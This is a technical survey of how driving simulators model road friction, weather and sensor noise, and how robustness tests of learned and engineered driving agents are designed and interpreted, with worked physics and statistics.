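A simulator can show a wet or snowy road without making it more slippery than a dry one. According to CARLA's *1st. World and client*, weather changes "do not affect physics" and are only visuals for the camera sensors. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, repeats CARLA's description of each weather setting, including that rain and puddles affect only the colour camera and that wind does not push the car. The weather settings in CARLA's source code include rain, puddles, wetness, fog and dust storms, but not snow or friction.

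Setting CARLA's rain to 100% disturbs only one type of sensor. The tester has to add false LiDAR points and loss of grip separately, with values that fit that rain.

CARLA offers two ways to change tire grip. The first, described in *How to add friction triggers*, uses invisible boxes that the tester places on the map while the simulation runs to change the wheel friction of vehicles inside them. This function is still in the source file *FrictionTrigger.h*, which has a 2026 copyright notice. It appears to update a whole vehicle at once, so a box may not be able to put only the left wheels on ice. The second way is to set the friction of each wheel directly, as described in *How to control vehicle physics*, from the documentation of an older CARLA version.

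The example there uses friction values of 4.5 and 2.5, far above the coefficient of any ordinary road, so the setting is evidently not the μ in the stopping formula, and entering 0.3 may not produce a road with μ = 0.3. The tester can calibrate the setting with a braking run. If the car brakes fully from 20 m/s and stops after 68 m, the effective coefficient is 20² / (2 × 9.81 × 68) = 0.30. Repeating the run with rain switched on shows whether weather affects the physics in the installed version.

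### From weather to a friction coefficient

The simplest approach is to lower a single friction value. Chen, Feng and colleagues did this in an appendix to *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a study of learned driving policies deliberately trained to have hidden faults. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, they represented rain only by lowering wheel friction from 0.9 to 0.5, and fog only by setting a random 5% of the LiDAR values to zero.

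Such a model is easy to reproduce. However, for both types of policy without a hidden fault, the average reward is 85% of the normal value in fog and 65% in rain, each to within 0.01 of a reward point. Two different policies would be very unlikely to match so exactly over 100 drives, and the paper does not explain the match. The figures should therefore not be used as measurements of how much rain or fog harms a driving agent.

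Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, calculate the coefficient from the road surface and the depth of water on it. SceneFactory is a simulator that runs many small traffic scenes in parallel on one graphics card. Its friction model treats the contact between tyre and road as a layer of tiny bristles that bend and slip. Water lifts part of the tyre off the road, so fewer bristles touch it. The results for ordinary asphalt at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) are:

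| Depth of water | μ | Distance to stop from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.105 | 9 m |
| 0.3 mm | 0.959 | 10 m |
| 0.5 mm | 0.859 | 11 m |
| 1.0 mm | 0.001 or less | Almost 10 km or more |

In the model, a car goes from good grip to floating as the water deepens from 0.5 to 1 mm. Drivers routinely brake from 50 km/h in heavy rain, so this drop in grip is probably much too steep. Zhu and colleagues have not compared the friction model with measured braking or cornering forces, and describe it as physically motivated rather than validated. They also calculate the friction coefficient μ once, at 50 km/h, and keep it fixed, although a faster car floats more easily.

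SceneFactory also provides evidence that tyre forces matter to a learned policy even on dry roads. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with a simple geometric model of motion, in which the car never slips, and another with simulated wheels, suspension and contact forces. The car responded differently to the same steering command in the two simulators. The first policy reached its goal in every case in its own simulator but in only 47.3% of cases in the more physically detailed one. The second policy, tested in the simpler simulator, reached its goal in 99.5% of cases but collided with another vehicle in 48.2%.

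### One limit for braking and steering

A tyre has to share its grip between braking and steering. If Fₓ is the force along the wheel's direction, Fᵧ the sideways force and F_z the load on the wheel, then

√(Fₓ² + Fᵧ²) ≤ μF_z.

Straight-line braking tests do not show how a curve limits braking and speed on a slippery road. An ego vehicle taking a curve with a radius of 200 m at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 2 m/s². With μ = 0.8, the tyres can provide 7.85 m/s² in total, which leaves 7.6 m/s² for braking. With μ = 0.3, the total is 2.94 m/s², which leaves only 2.2 m/s² for braking. With μ = 0.1, the vehicle cannot follow the curve above 14 m/s, even without braking.

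A single friction coefficient for the whole road cannot represent effects such as the position of an ice patch. If 20 m of ice with μ = 0.1 begins where the ego vehicle starts to brake on an otherwise dry road, the stopping distance grows from 25 to 43 m. If the ice begins 30 m further on, the car stops before reaching it.

The left and right wheels can also be on different surfaces. If a 1,400 kg car brakes fully with its left wheels on ice (μ = 0.1) and its right wheels on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), the right wheels produce a braking force of about 5,500 N and the left wheels about 700 N. The difference turns the car towards the dry side. A simulation that used the average friction coefficient of 0.45 for all wheels would give about the same total braking force but would not turn the car.

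A single friction coefficient also does not capture the difference between a rolling and a sliding tyre. BeamNG's *Physics Materials*, from the documentation of a vehicle simulator, gives each surface a static and a usually lower sliding coefficient, with a gradual transition between them. Anti-lock brakes exploit this difference by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second, which keeps the wheels turning and maintains some steering. If the simulator uses the same coefficient for locked and rolling wheels, it cannot show how much braking force the anti-lock system preserves.

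### The same traffic on 21 different roads

*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds hills, patches of different friction and forces at each wheel to the earlier simulator. In each physics step, 240 times a second, the program finds where each wheel touches the road, looks up the height and friction there, and calculates the load from the compression of the suspension. If the braking and steering forces together exceed the limit, it scales both down. The model has no anti-lock brakes and does not reduce grip when a tyre slides, and the team has not calibrated it against a real vehicle.

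The experiment used the same traffic on roads that differed only in friction and slope. Twelve vehicles drove along a straight two-lane road whose right lane closed after 150 m, so the five that started in that lane had to merge. One of the 21 conditions was a flat, dry road. Eight had lower friction in the closing lane between 40 and 180 m, with values from 0.70 to 0.05. Eight others had slopes from 4% uphill to 8% downhill, and the last four combined slope and low friction.

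Five types of controller took turns driving all twelve vehicles. The two engineered types were a car-following rule (IDM-17) and a planner that compares several possible paths (PDM-Closed-17). Of the three learned types, the first trained only on flat, dry roads, the second continued training on varied roads, and the third did the same but also received the exact friction and slope at six points up to 40 m ahead. Zhu and colleagues trained four policies of each learned type with different random seeds and ran each policy in 1,024 versions of the traffic scene per condition, compared with 32 for the engineered controllers.

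A vehicle succeeds if it passes a line 20 m beyond the start of the closure without first colliding, leaving the road or entering the closed section. The table gives the approximate share of vehicles that succeeded.

| Controller | Dry, flat road | μ = 0.35 | μ = 0.18 | μ = 0.08 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, dry roads only | 81% | 54% | 24% | 12% |
| Learned, varied roads | 87% | 75% | 38% | 17% |
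| Learned, varied roads and preview | 86% | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| IDM-17 | 68% | 67% | 50% | 22% |
| PDM-Closed-17 | 100% | 94% | 81% | 53% |

The abstract reports that success fell by 18% at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.18. This figure matches the losses of the engineered controllers, 18 and 19 percentage points, but the learned types lost 26 to 57 points on average.

Policies of the same type also varied widely around the averages. At μ = 0.18, the four policies trained only on dry roads lost between 21 and 90 points, and the four with preview lost between 6 and 47. A comparison that trained only one policy of each type could have ranked the types in almost any order. Slope had much less effect than friction, changing success by at most about one point for seven of the twelve learned policies.

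Low friction in the closing lane also reduced success in the open lane, where the road was still dry. At μ = 0.18, the open lane's success rate fell from 82–88% to 28–62%, depending on the type of learned policy. Most of this drop occurs because the simulator restarts the whole scene when a sliding car overturns and counts every vehicle that has not yet crossed the line as a failure. The open lane's collision rate is better evidence of how far the danger spread, and it rose only from about 1% to 3–6%.

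The share of vehicles with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 s rose for all twelve learned policies at every friction coefficient (μ) of 0.12 or less. However, TTC does not account for friction. An ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a stationary car, has a TTC of 3 s on any surface. It needs to decelerate at 3.33 m/s² to stop in time, which is easy on dry asphalt but impossible at μ = 0.3. Zhu and colleagues compared the braking each vehicle needed with the grip left after steering. At μ ≤ 0.12, vehicles that needed more braking than the remaining grip allowed were 11 to 30 times as likely as the others to fail one to two seconds later. When TTC was above 1.5 s, they were still 10 to 25 times as likely to fail. This is a correlation, but it suggests that tests on slippery roads should record needed and available braking along with TTC.

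### Lane keeping on simulated snow

Jalal Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, trained policies to keep a car in its lane in CARLA. They added artificial snowflakes to the camera images, removed some lane markings and set the friction coefficient to 0.6 for training and 0.5 for the final test. They describe 0.5 as typical of icy or compacted snow, but it is closer to wet asphalt. They don't say how they set the value in CARLA or whether they checked it with a braking run.

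They represented further uncertainty about the car's response by disturbing the policy's commands during training. A second network, the adversary, learned to make the driving worse, and the car received the mixture

ã = (1 − α)a + αā,

where a is the policy's command, ā is the adversary's and α is 0.1. If the policy steers straight ahead (0) and the adversary steers fully to the left (−1), the car steers 10% to the left. This makes a policy less sensitive to errors in its commands, but it is a poor substitute for ice. At μ = 0.1, full braking produces only an eighth of the deceleration available at μ = 0.8, while a gentle command may work normally. The mixture has the same weight whether or not the tyres are near their limit.

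Both of the study's new methods train against this adversary. AR-RDPG first removes snowflakes from the image and estimates the curve of the lane centre. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, then chooses the steering and throttle. AR-CADPG computes these commands directly from the image and the car's motion, using an attention mechanism to give more weight to the useful parts of the image.

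| Policy | Typical lane error (RMSE) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no adversary | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG, with adversary | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

The figures are averages over 50 random routes. Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues say the error measures how closely the car followed the lane centre, but their formula subtracts the true sideways position from a predicted one, which would measure perception instead. They report no results on a dry road and no speeds, so the table cannot show how much of the error low friction caused. It may have caused very little. At 10 m/s, for example, a curve with a radius of 50 m requires 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and a road with μ = 0.5 allows 4.9 m/s².

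The two new policies also drove a small robotic car with a Jetson Nano computer, after further training on real driving data. The track consisted of tatami mats with lane markings, artificial snow and patches of oil. The paper reports that AR-CADPG followed the lane more steadily, but gives no measurements for these runs. The experiment shows that the policy can run on a small computer and work with a real camera and motors.

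A test with a model car on an oily mat provides little evidence about how a full-size car behaves on snow. The same stopping formula applies to both, but at μ = 0.3 a model car travelling at 2 m/s slides only 0.7 m, compared with 68 m for the ego vehicle. Small wheels on an oily mat also grip differently from tyres that carry more than a tonne and compress the snow beneath them.

### Failing to detect a slippery road and failing to adapt

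A camera may show that a road is white or shiny, but it doesn't measure the friction coefficient μ. An agent can estimate grip from wheel slip, which is the difference between the car's speed and the tyre's surface speed, as a percentage of the car's speed. If the car travels at 20 m/s and the surface speed of the braked tyre is 16 m/s, the slip is 20%. A large slip under light braking indicates a slippery road.

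Gentle driving may not reveal that a road is slippery. In one check of SceneFactory-3D, a car making a small sideways correction at 17 m/s followed the same path at every friction coefficient (μ) from 1.0 down to 0.12, because the tyres never reached their limit. At 0.05 it left the lane. Real tyres may give more warning than the simulated ones. Even so, an agent that first detects low grip when it brakes for an obstacle 60 m ahead cannot stop in time at μ = 0.3, because it needs 68 m.

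A car that has already slipped could warn others over V2X. Suppose an icy stretch with μ = 0.1 begins at a bend where the ego vehicle can see only 60 m ahead. To be able to stop within that distance, it has to enter the ice at no more than 10.8 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² on the dry road takes 71 m, so the warning has to reach the vehicle at least 71 m before the bend. A few seconds of message age would matter less than for a position report, because ice doesn't usually form or melt that quickly. But the agent must not interpret the absence of a warning as a dry road.

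If an agent drives too fast on ice, the tester needs to know whether it failed to detect the low friction or detected it and failed to adapt. One way is to repeat the same run with different information:

1. The agent drives on the slippery road without being told the friction.
2. It receives the correct friction value. If it now drives safely, the problem was detection.
3. It receives the value for a dry road while the road stays slippery. If its driving is the same as in the second run, it ignores the information.

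The tester also needs to run a controller that is given the friction and slows down in time. If that controller crashes too, the task may be physically impossible. The second and third runs require an agent that accepts friction as an input. For other agents, the tester can place a harmless slippery patch early on the route and check whether the agent drives more slowly after sliding on it.

In the original SceneFactory, Zhu and colleagues compared a policy that received the road type and water depth with one that did not. On a moderately wet road (μ = 0.86), both reached their goals in 78% of cases, but the peak braking needed to avoid a crash averaged 27.8 m/s² for the informed policy and 58.7 m/s² for the other. Both values far exceed what any of these roads allows, so very close encounters must dominate the averages. The informed policy also needed less braking on the dry road (37.1 compared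 with 50.2 m/s²), so friction does not explain the whole difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether the wet setting lowered the simulated grip or only changed the policy's input.

The preview policies in SceneFactory-3D used their preview in earlier tests on other roads, where replacing it with values for a dry, flat road lowered success by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points on several slippery surfaces. In the lane-closure task, however, no policy slowed noticeably before the slippery patch. Speeds 20 m before the patch differed from those on the dry road by −0.2 to +1.3 m/s, even for the policies that received the patch's exact friction. The same policies entered an 8% descent 1.0 to 2.4 m/s more slowly, which shows that they could act on some information about the road ahead.

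## Impulse noise in sensor readings

Impulse noise replaces a few sensor readings with extreme values and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a bit error can turn a grey pixel white, and a single GPS reading can be off by 50 m. Fog, by contrast, weakens every measurement by an amount that depends on distance. Impulse noise takes only a few lines of code to inject, but its effect depends on the type of data, how many frames it affects and how the agent combines those frames.

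### Images, point clouds and signals

To add salt-and-pepper noise to a greyscale image, the tester sets a density p. Each pixel turns black with probability p/2, turns white with probability p/2, and otherwise keeps its value. In an image of 168 by 168 pixels, the size Palanisamy's driving policies received, p = 0.02 changes about 560 of the 28,224 pixels. If the program treats the red, green and blue values of a colour image separately, the same setting alters 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of the pixels and produces coloured dots. A test report should therefore state whether the noise was applied to whole pixels or to each colour value separately.

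In a point cloud, impulse noise moves a few points far from their true positions. The tester can keep a laser beam's direction and replace its measured distance, so that a point on a car 60 m away appears 5 m away. Real LiDARs can produce similar errors through cross talk, in which one sensor picks up another's pulses. *Diff-KD* (2026) tests cooperative perception with seven LiDAR corruptions, including cross talk, missing beams and faulty echoes.

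In a signal over time, an impulse is a spike, such as the third value in ego vehicle speed readings of 20, 20, 60 and 20 m/s. A spike in position causes more error if the software calculates speed from successive positions. At ten readings a second, a 30 m jump adds 300 m/s to the calculated speed, and the return to the true position subtracts 300 m/s one reading later.

Palanisamy's proposal does not define "impulse", which could also mean a sudden push on the vehicle, since in mechanics an impulse is a force multiplied by the time it acts. A sideways impulse of 1,400 N·s gives a 1,400 kg car a sideways speed of 1 m/s if the tyres do not resist it. The push changes the car's motion but leaves the sensors accurate, so it tests how the agent recovers its lane position rather than how it handles bad data.

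### Comparison with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds a small random error to every reading, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. One way to compare it fairly with impulse noise is to give both the same mean squared error. For a pixel of brightness x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the mean squared error of impulse noise is

(p/2)·x² + (p/2)·(1 − x)².

For a mid-grey pixel, x = 0.5 and the error is p/4. With p = 0.02 this is 0.005, the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = √0.005 ≈ 0.07. For a black or white pixel the error is p/2, twice as large, so the match holds only for a mid-grey image.

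| Mid-grey image | Impulse noise, p = 0.02 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Pixels changed | 2% | Practically all |
| Pixels wrong by more than 0.3 | 2% | 0.002% |
| After a 3 × 3 median filter | About 1 pixel in 40 million still wrong | Standard deviation of 0.03 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it. In a flat grey area, a black or white pixel falls at one end of the sorted values, so the middle value is still grey. The filter fails only if at least five of the nine pixels are black or at least five are white. Gaussian noise slightly changes all nine values, so the filter leaves some error in almost every pixel, though it reduces the typical error by about 60%.

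The median filter also damages clean images. A distant lane marking one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in the 3×3 square, so the filter erases it. For a signal over time, the median of the last three readings removes a single spike, but while the signal is steadily rising or falling, it returns the previous reading. With readings every 0.05 s, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 1 m during that delay.

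A neural network may also react differently to the two kinds of noise. Its first layer typically computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, and on the mid-grey image these sums vary equally under both. The next step usually sets low sums to zero and passes on high ones. If it passes on only jumps above 0.3, impulse noise triggers a response at 2% of the pixels and Gaussian noise at almost none. Lowering that threshold to 0.05 raises the share for Gaussian noise to about half the pixels, while the share for impulse noise stays at 2%. Which noise is worse therefore depends on what the network has learned.

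Matching impulse noise to Gaussian noise by mean squared error works even less well for LiDAR. Moving one point in a thousand by 50 m gives the same mean squared error as adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 m to every point. The Gaussian noise would make a car unrecognizable, while the impulse noise leaves the other 999 points unchanged.

### One frame or every frame

A tester can damage one frame, add new noise to every frame, or damage the same pixels in every frame, as a faulty sensor would. A false obstacle that makes the ego vehicle brake fully has little effect if it appears in a single 0.05 s frame and the agent uses only the latest frame, because the car slows by just 0.4 m/s on a dry road.

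Many learned policies receive several recent frames at once so they can detect motion. If a policy decides five times a second and receives the last five frames, one damaged frame stays in its input for five decisions, or one second. If the policy brakes fully for that long, the car slows from 20 to 12.2 m/s. The four clean frames could help the policy recognize the damaged one, but only if it learned to do so in training.

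The tester should add noise to each frame once, when the sensor records it, and keep that noise while the frame remains in the stack. Adding new noise to the whole stack before every decision would change old measurements, which no real sensor does.

A recurrent network keeps information from earlier readings in an internal memory. A simple example is a speed estimate that combines 90% of the previous estimate with 10% of the new reading, which makes the error from a spike smaller but longer-lasting. If one reading jumps from 20 to 60 m/s, the estimate rises to only 24 m/s, but it is still 21.4 m/s after ten clean readings. A trained network's memory is more complicated, so the tester has to measure how long a spike affects its commands.

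A tracker can reject a single spike. If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s and the sensor records 20 frames per second, the distance should shrink by 1 m per frame, so the tracker can ignore a reading that jumps from 60 to 5 m. It may also require three detections in a row before it reports a new object, but a faulty beam that returns 5 m in every frame passes this test after 0.15 s. Small errors can also pass. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, shifts of at most 0.5 m caused errors of several metres in the predicted path.

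Noise that changes every frame may harm steering less than noise that stays the same. If the steering errors in different frames are independent, their average over 20 frames is typically less than a quarter the size of a single error. A dead pixel can cause the same error in every frame, which makes the car drift steadily to one side.

### Noise in cooperative perception

The broadest evidence on noise in cooperative perception comes from *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten perception models on artificially corrupted camera images from two simulated datasets and one real one. The 14 corruptions, most at five levels of severity, were brightness, darkness, fog, frost, snow, a reduced number of colours, loss of whole cameras, three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, and images taken at different times. One of the three kinds of noise was impulse noise, the colour version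 of salt-and-pepper noise.

In the supplement to *RCP-Bench*, Du and colleagues compare the loss of accuracy with the change in the images' histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. They report that impulse, Gaussian and shot noise (random variation in the amount of light) changed the histograms least but reduced accuracy substantially, whereas snow and fewer colours reduced accuracy least despite noticeably changing the histograms.

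The supplement's own results support this for fewer colours but not for snow. The table gives the average share of detection accuracy that the cooperative models lost and excludes the comparison model that used only the ego vehicle's cameras.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Impulse noise | Gaussian noise | Snow | Fewer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V-C (simulated) | 35–68% | 84% lost | 83% lost | 80% lost | 31% lost |
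| V2XSet-C (simulated) | 31–54% | 88% lost | 85% lost | 78% lost | 40% lost |
| DAIR-V2X-C (real) | 2–6% | 32% lost | 33% lost | 87% lost | 31% lost |

Snow was nearly as harmful as impulse noise on the simulated images and far more harmful on the real ones. The real-image result is weak evidence because the models detected so little even on clean images, but a separate experiment supports it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, added severe snow only to the roadside camera's images in the same real dataset. Accuracy fell from 10.83% to 1.16%, below the 1.65% that the vehicle achieved alone.

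Du and colleagues' wider conclusion that the histogram does not predict the loss of accuracy still holds. A histogram does not record where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of an image would make every car unrecognizable without changing the histogram.

The nearly equal losses under impulse and Gaussian noise do not show that networks respond to the two in the same way, because the losses also depend on how strong each noise is at a given severity level. The supplement does not indicate that Du and colleagues matched the two noises by mean squared error.

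Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. Many of these networks rescale their internal values using a mean and variance recorded during training, which no longer match when noise changes those values. Impulse noise on OPV2V-C lowered the accuracy of CoBEVT, one of the models, from 40.49% to 5.65%. Recalculating the mean and variance from the test images raised it to 20.14%. Adding RCP-Mix, which mixes the statistics of different vehicles' features during training, raised it further to 24.20%.

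In a connected system, recalculating the mean and variance can also let one vehicle's degraded images worsen another vehicle's detection. When Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated one shared mean and variance for an ego vehicle with clean images and partners with degraded ones, the ego vehicle's detection from its own images fell by 3.6 to 6.7 percentage points. They tested fog, blur, brightness and blocked cameras but not impulse noise. Testers should therefore degrade the images of one vehicle at a time as well as those of all vehicles together.

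### Poor perception and nearly normal driving

All the *RCP-Bench* results are open-loop. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested both a perception model and a driving policy in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They found 38 kinds of image perturbation in earlier work and kept 32 that left the road recognizable and ran fast enough. Speed mattered because the simulators didn't wait for the perturbation program. Zoom blur took 96 ms per frame, longer than the interval between frames, and would have delayed the test.

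The perception model, SegFormer, labels each pixel of an image with a class such as road or vehicle. The driving policy, DAVE-2, is a neural network trained on human driving to calculate steering and throttle from a camera image. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran DAVE-2 on ten roads at five noise levels, for 50 runs per perturbation in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They perturbed every frame. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 s.

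| Perturbation | SegFormer: average overlap with correct labels | DAVE-2: successful runs, Udacity | Average time of successful runs, Udacity | DAVE-2: successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 97 s | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 130 s | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 96 s | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 33 s | 96% |

Impulse noise was one of the two most harmful perturbations for SegFormer, whose overlap fell to 0.21 at the most severe level, but it caused only two failures in 100 runs of DAVE-2. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 leave the lane in 35 of 50 Udacity runs. Perception accuracy would therefore have been a badly misleading way to rank perturbations for DAVE-2.

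The comparison does not show that closed-loop driving corrects perception errors, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, and SegFormer did not supply DAVE-2's input. To test for such correction, a tester would have to record the perception errors of the driving agent itself. The strengths are also not comparable across perturbations, because Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five steps.

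In Udacity, impulse noise made DAVE-2's successful runs take 34% longer. It also increased the car's sideways movement relative to the lane, which the study calls jitter, from 2.8% to 11.0%. Gaussian noise increased jitter to 44.8%. Both failures under impulse noise were time-outs, so a test that counted only lane departures would have recorded no failures.

### An agent that stops under noise

*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, reports a stronger form of this behaviour in a learned policy that parks a car in CARLA. Without noise, the policy succeeds in 96% of attempts. It receives 61 LiDAR distances and some vehicle signals, stacked over five frames at five frames a second. Because the 61 beams are spread all around the car, neighbouring beams are 0.5 m apart at a distance of 5 m, so a few false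 readings can hide a parked car or make one appear where there is none.

The tests covered three situations with a high risk of collision, taken from successful runs, and two dangerous sets of commands for each, such as throttle of at least 90% with a sharp left turn. Each test used Marabou, a program that translates a neural network into mathematical constraints and searches for an input that produces a given output. Without noise, Marabou found no dangerous command in any of the six tests.

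Next, they added Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise to the LiDAR distances, with 1,000 repetitions at each noise level. In most tests, dangerous commands became more frequent as the noise grew, reaching 11% in one test with Gaussian noise, then became less frequent beyond a certain level because the policy increasingly kept the car stationary. Gaussian noise did more harm overall. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the share of stationary cases levelled off at about 50%.

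Bellotti and colleagues argue that heavy penalties for collisions in training taught the policy to move only when it was safe. A simpler possible explanation is that the network produces low throttle for inputs unlike any in its training, without having learned caution. The policy was trained on inputs between −1 and 1, and strong Gaussian noise often exceeded that range, whereas salt-and-pepper noise stayed within it.

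Formal verification adds limited certainty here because the results cover only the noise patterns that Bellotti and colleagues sampled. Each of the three situations was a single recorded input, and the researchers leave the verification of whole ranges of inputs to future work. They also judged single decisions without letting the car drive on, so they did not measure collisions. It is unclear whether the noise entered one of the five stacked frames or all of them.

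Counting only collisions can make a stationary car look safe. Suppose an agent has 2 collisions in 100 runs without noise, 9 at a noise density of 2%, and none at 20%, because it no longer moves. The agent would appear safest under the heaviest noise. Measuring collisions per kilometre does not solve this, because an agent that never moves has no distance to divide by.

The driving score handles this case better because an agent that never starts completes 0% of the route and scores zero. But an agent that stops when the noise begins 90% of the way along the route still scores 90. The tester should therefore vary when the noise begins and record how far the car travels afterwards, how long it is stationary and where it stops.

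Stopping may be the right response in a car park, where Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the car could then ask the driver to take over, but on a road it can cause a crash. If the ego vehicle brakes fully from 20 m/s, a driver following 15 m behind who brakes equally hard one second later will hit it. The tester should therefore also count collisions in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle.

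To find out whether the agent stopped out of caution, the tester can end the noise after five seconds and check whether the agent drives on. A second run with the same noise on an empty road shows whether the agent stops even when there is nothing to hit. As another control, the tester can apply a median filter to the images before they reach the agent. If the agent then drives normally in heavy salt-and-pepper noise, a few lines of code can fix the fault, provided that the filter does not make the agent drive worse on clean images.

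## Searching for harmful perturbations and combinations of them

Raising the strength of one disturbance step by step shows how the agent handles that disturbance, but leaves nearly all combinations untested. A tester can add random runs from a stated distribution to estimate a failure rate, or search adversarially for any failure within stated limits. An agent that crashes in one of a million random runs has a low failure rate, but an attacker who can reproduce that run's conditions can make it crash every time.

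### Estimating how often the agent fails

To estimate a failure rate, the tester first specifies the distribution of conditions, for example how often the road is wet, how dense the fog is and how many messages the channel loses. A program draws the conditions of each run from this distribution, and the tester counts the failures. With k failures in n independent runs, the estimate is p = k/n, and its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). Ten failures in 100 runs give an estimate of 10%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. With 100 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is the same but the margin falls to 2 points.

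If no run fails, this formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would become unlikely. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, so 300 runs without a failure put the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the limit is about 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

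The bound holds only for independent runs from the stated distribution, so 300 frames from one drive do not count as 300 runs. If the channel in those runs loses each message independently, the bound does not apply to a channel that loses messages in bursts. If engineers repair the agent after studying its failures, the tester needs new random conditions, because the repair may work only for the old ones.

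The tester can measure the effect of one disturbance by running each situation twice, with and without it. Both runs use the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so they begin with the same traffic and weather. Suppose the agent fails in 20 of 200 runs without the disturbance and in 32 of 200 with it. If the two sets use different seeds, the difference is 6 points with a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. With shared seeds, the agent might fail in both runs on 18 seeds, only without the disturbance on 2, and only with it on 14. If the disturbance had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about once in 240 such tests.

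Pairing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one requires a separate random-number generator for the disturbance. If traffic and message loss share one generator, each random draw for a lost message also changes the later traffic. Even with separate generators, the two runs diverge once the agent issues a different command. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that the simulator also adds some randomness of its own. The tester should therefore run a few undisturbed seeds twice to measure how much this randomness alone changes the result.

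### The adversary's budget and knowledge

Whether any allowed disturbance causes a failure is an optimisation problem. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, give the standard form for a single decision. From the true input x, the adversary looks for an altered input x′ that solves

maximize L(f(x), f(x′)) subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

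where f is the neural network, L measures how much its output changes, and ε is the budget. The way of measuring ‖x − x′‖ determines what the budget allows. It can limit the largest change to any one reading, which permits small errors everywhere. If it limits the number of changed readings, the adversary can produce impulse noise. For lost messages, the natural budget is the number of messages the adversary may delete.

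A large change in one command, such as hard braking on an empty road, may do no harm. To find crashes, the adversary has to use closed-loop runs and choose a whole sequence of disturbances, δ₁ to δ_T, that maximizes the probability of a collision during the run, with each δₜ inside the budget.

The result also depends on what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the network's weights and can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each reading would alter the output. The simplest such method takes a single step along the gradient. A black-box adversary can only try inputs and observe the results, and a more restricted one cannot do that either. Testers usually have the weights, so they can search with more knowledge than a real attacker would.

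If a search finds no harmful perturbation, a better search may still find one. Schott and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the output probabilities of the first. The method makes small changes to the input less effective, but stronger attacks still defeat it.

### Guided selection in CooTest

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *CooTest*, look for cases in which cooperative perception misses a vehicle that the ego vehicle detects correctly on its own. They call this a misleading cooperation error. They tested six LiDAR perception models on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from real connected vehicles, so the tests were open-loop and involved no driving policy. Seven operators alter the recordings: rain, snow, fog, late data, misaligned positions and two kinds of corrupted features. None of them changes where the vehicles really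 are, so the original scene still gives the correct answer and nobody has to label the altered one. The search works as follows:

1. The program takes a recorded scene and applies one operator at a random strength, such as a delay of up to 300 ms.
2. It detects vehicles once from the ego vehicle's data alone and once from the combined data.
3. It gives the scene a score, which is higher the less the two sets of detections overlap. Detections in which the ego vehicle has high confidence count for more.
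4. It adds the scene to the list of tests. If the list is full, the scene replaces the lowest-ranked test, provided that its score is higher.
5. It repeats this for the other operators and scenes.

CooTest generates tests at random and uses the score only to choose which ones to keep. Each test contains only one operator, so CooTest cannot find harmful combinations of operators.

The printed score also has a flaw, because it divides the overlap by the number of vehicles that cooperative perception detects. Suppose the ego vehicle alone detects two cars, each with a confidence of 0.9. If cooperative perception detects both and nothing else, the overlap term is (0.9 + 0.9) / (2 × 2) = 0.45. If it misses one, the term is 0.9 / (2 × 1) = 0.45, so the miss does not change the score. When the partners contribute further detections, a missed car raises the score, but so does having more vehicles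 in the scene.

Guo and colleagues kept 10% of the generated scenes, once by score and once at random.

| Model | Errors, random | Errors, guided | Average precision, random | Average precision, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 723 | 1,030 | 51.1% | 30.8% |
| Late fusion | 454 | 1,202 | 48.7% | 43.6% |
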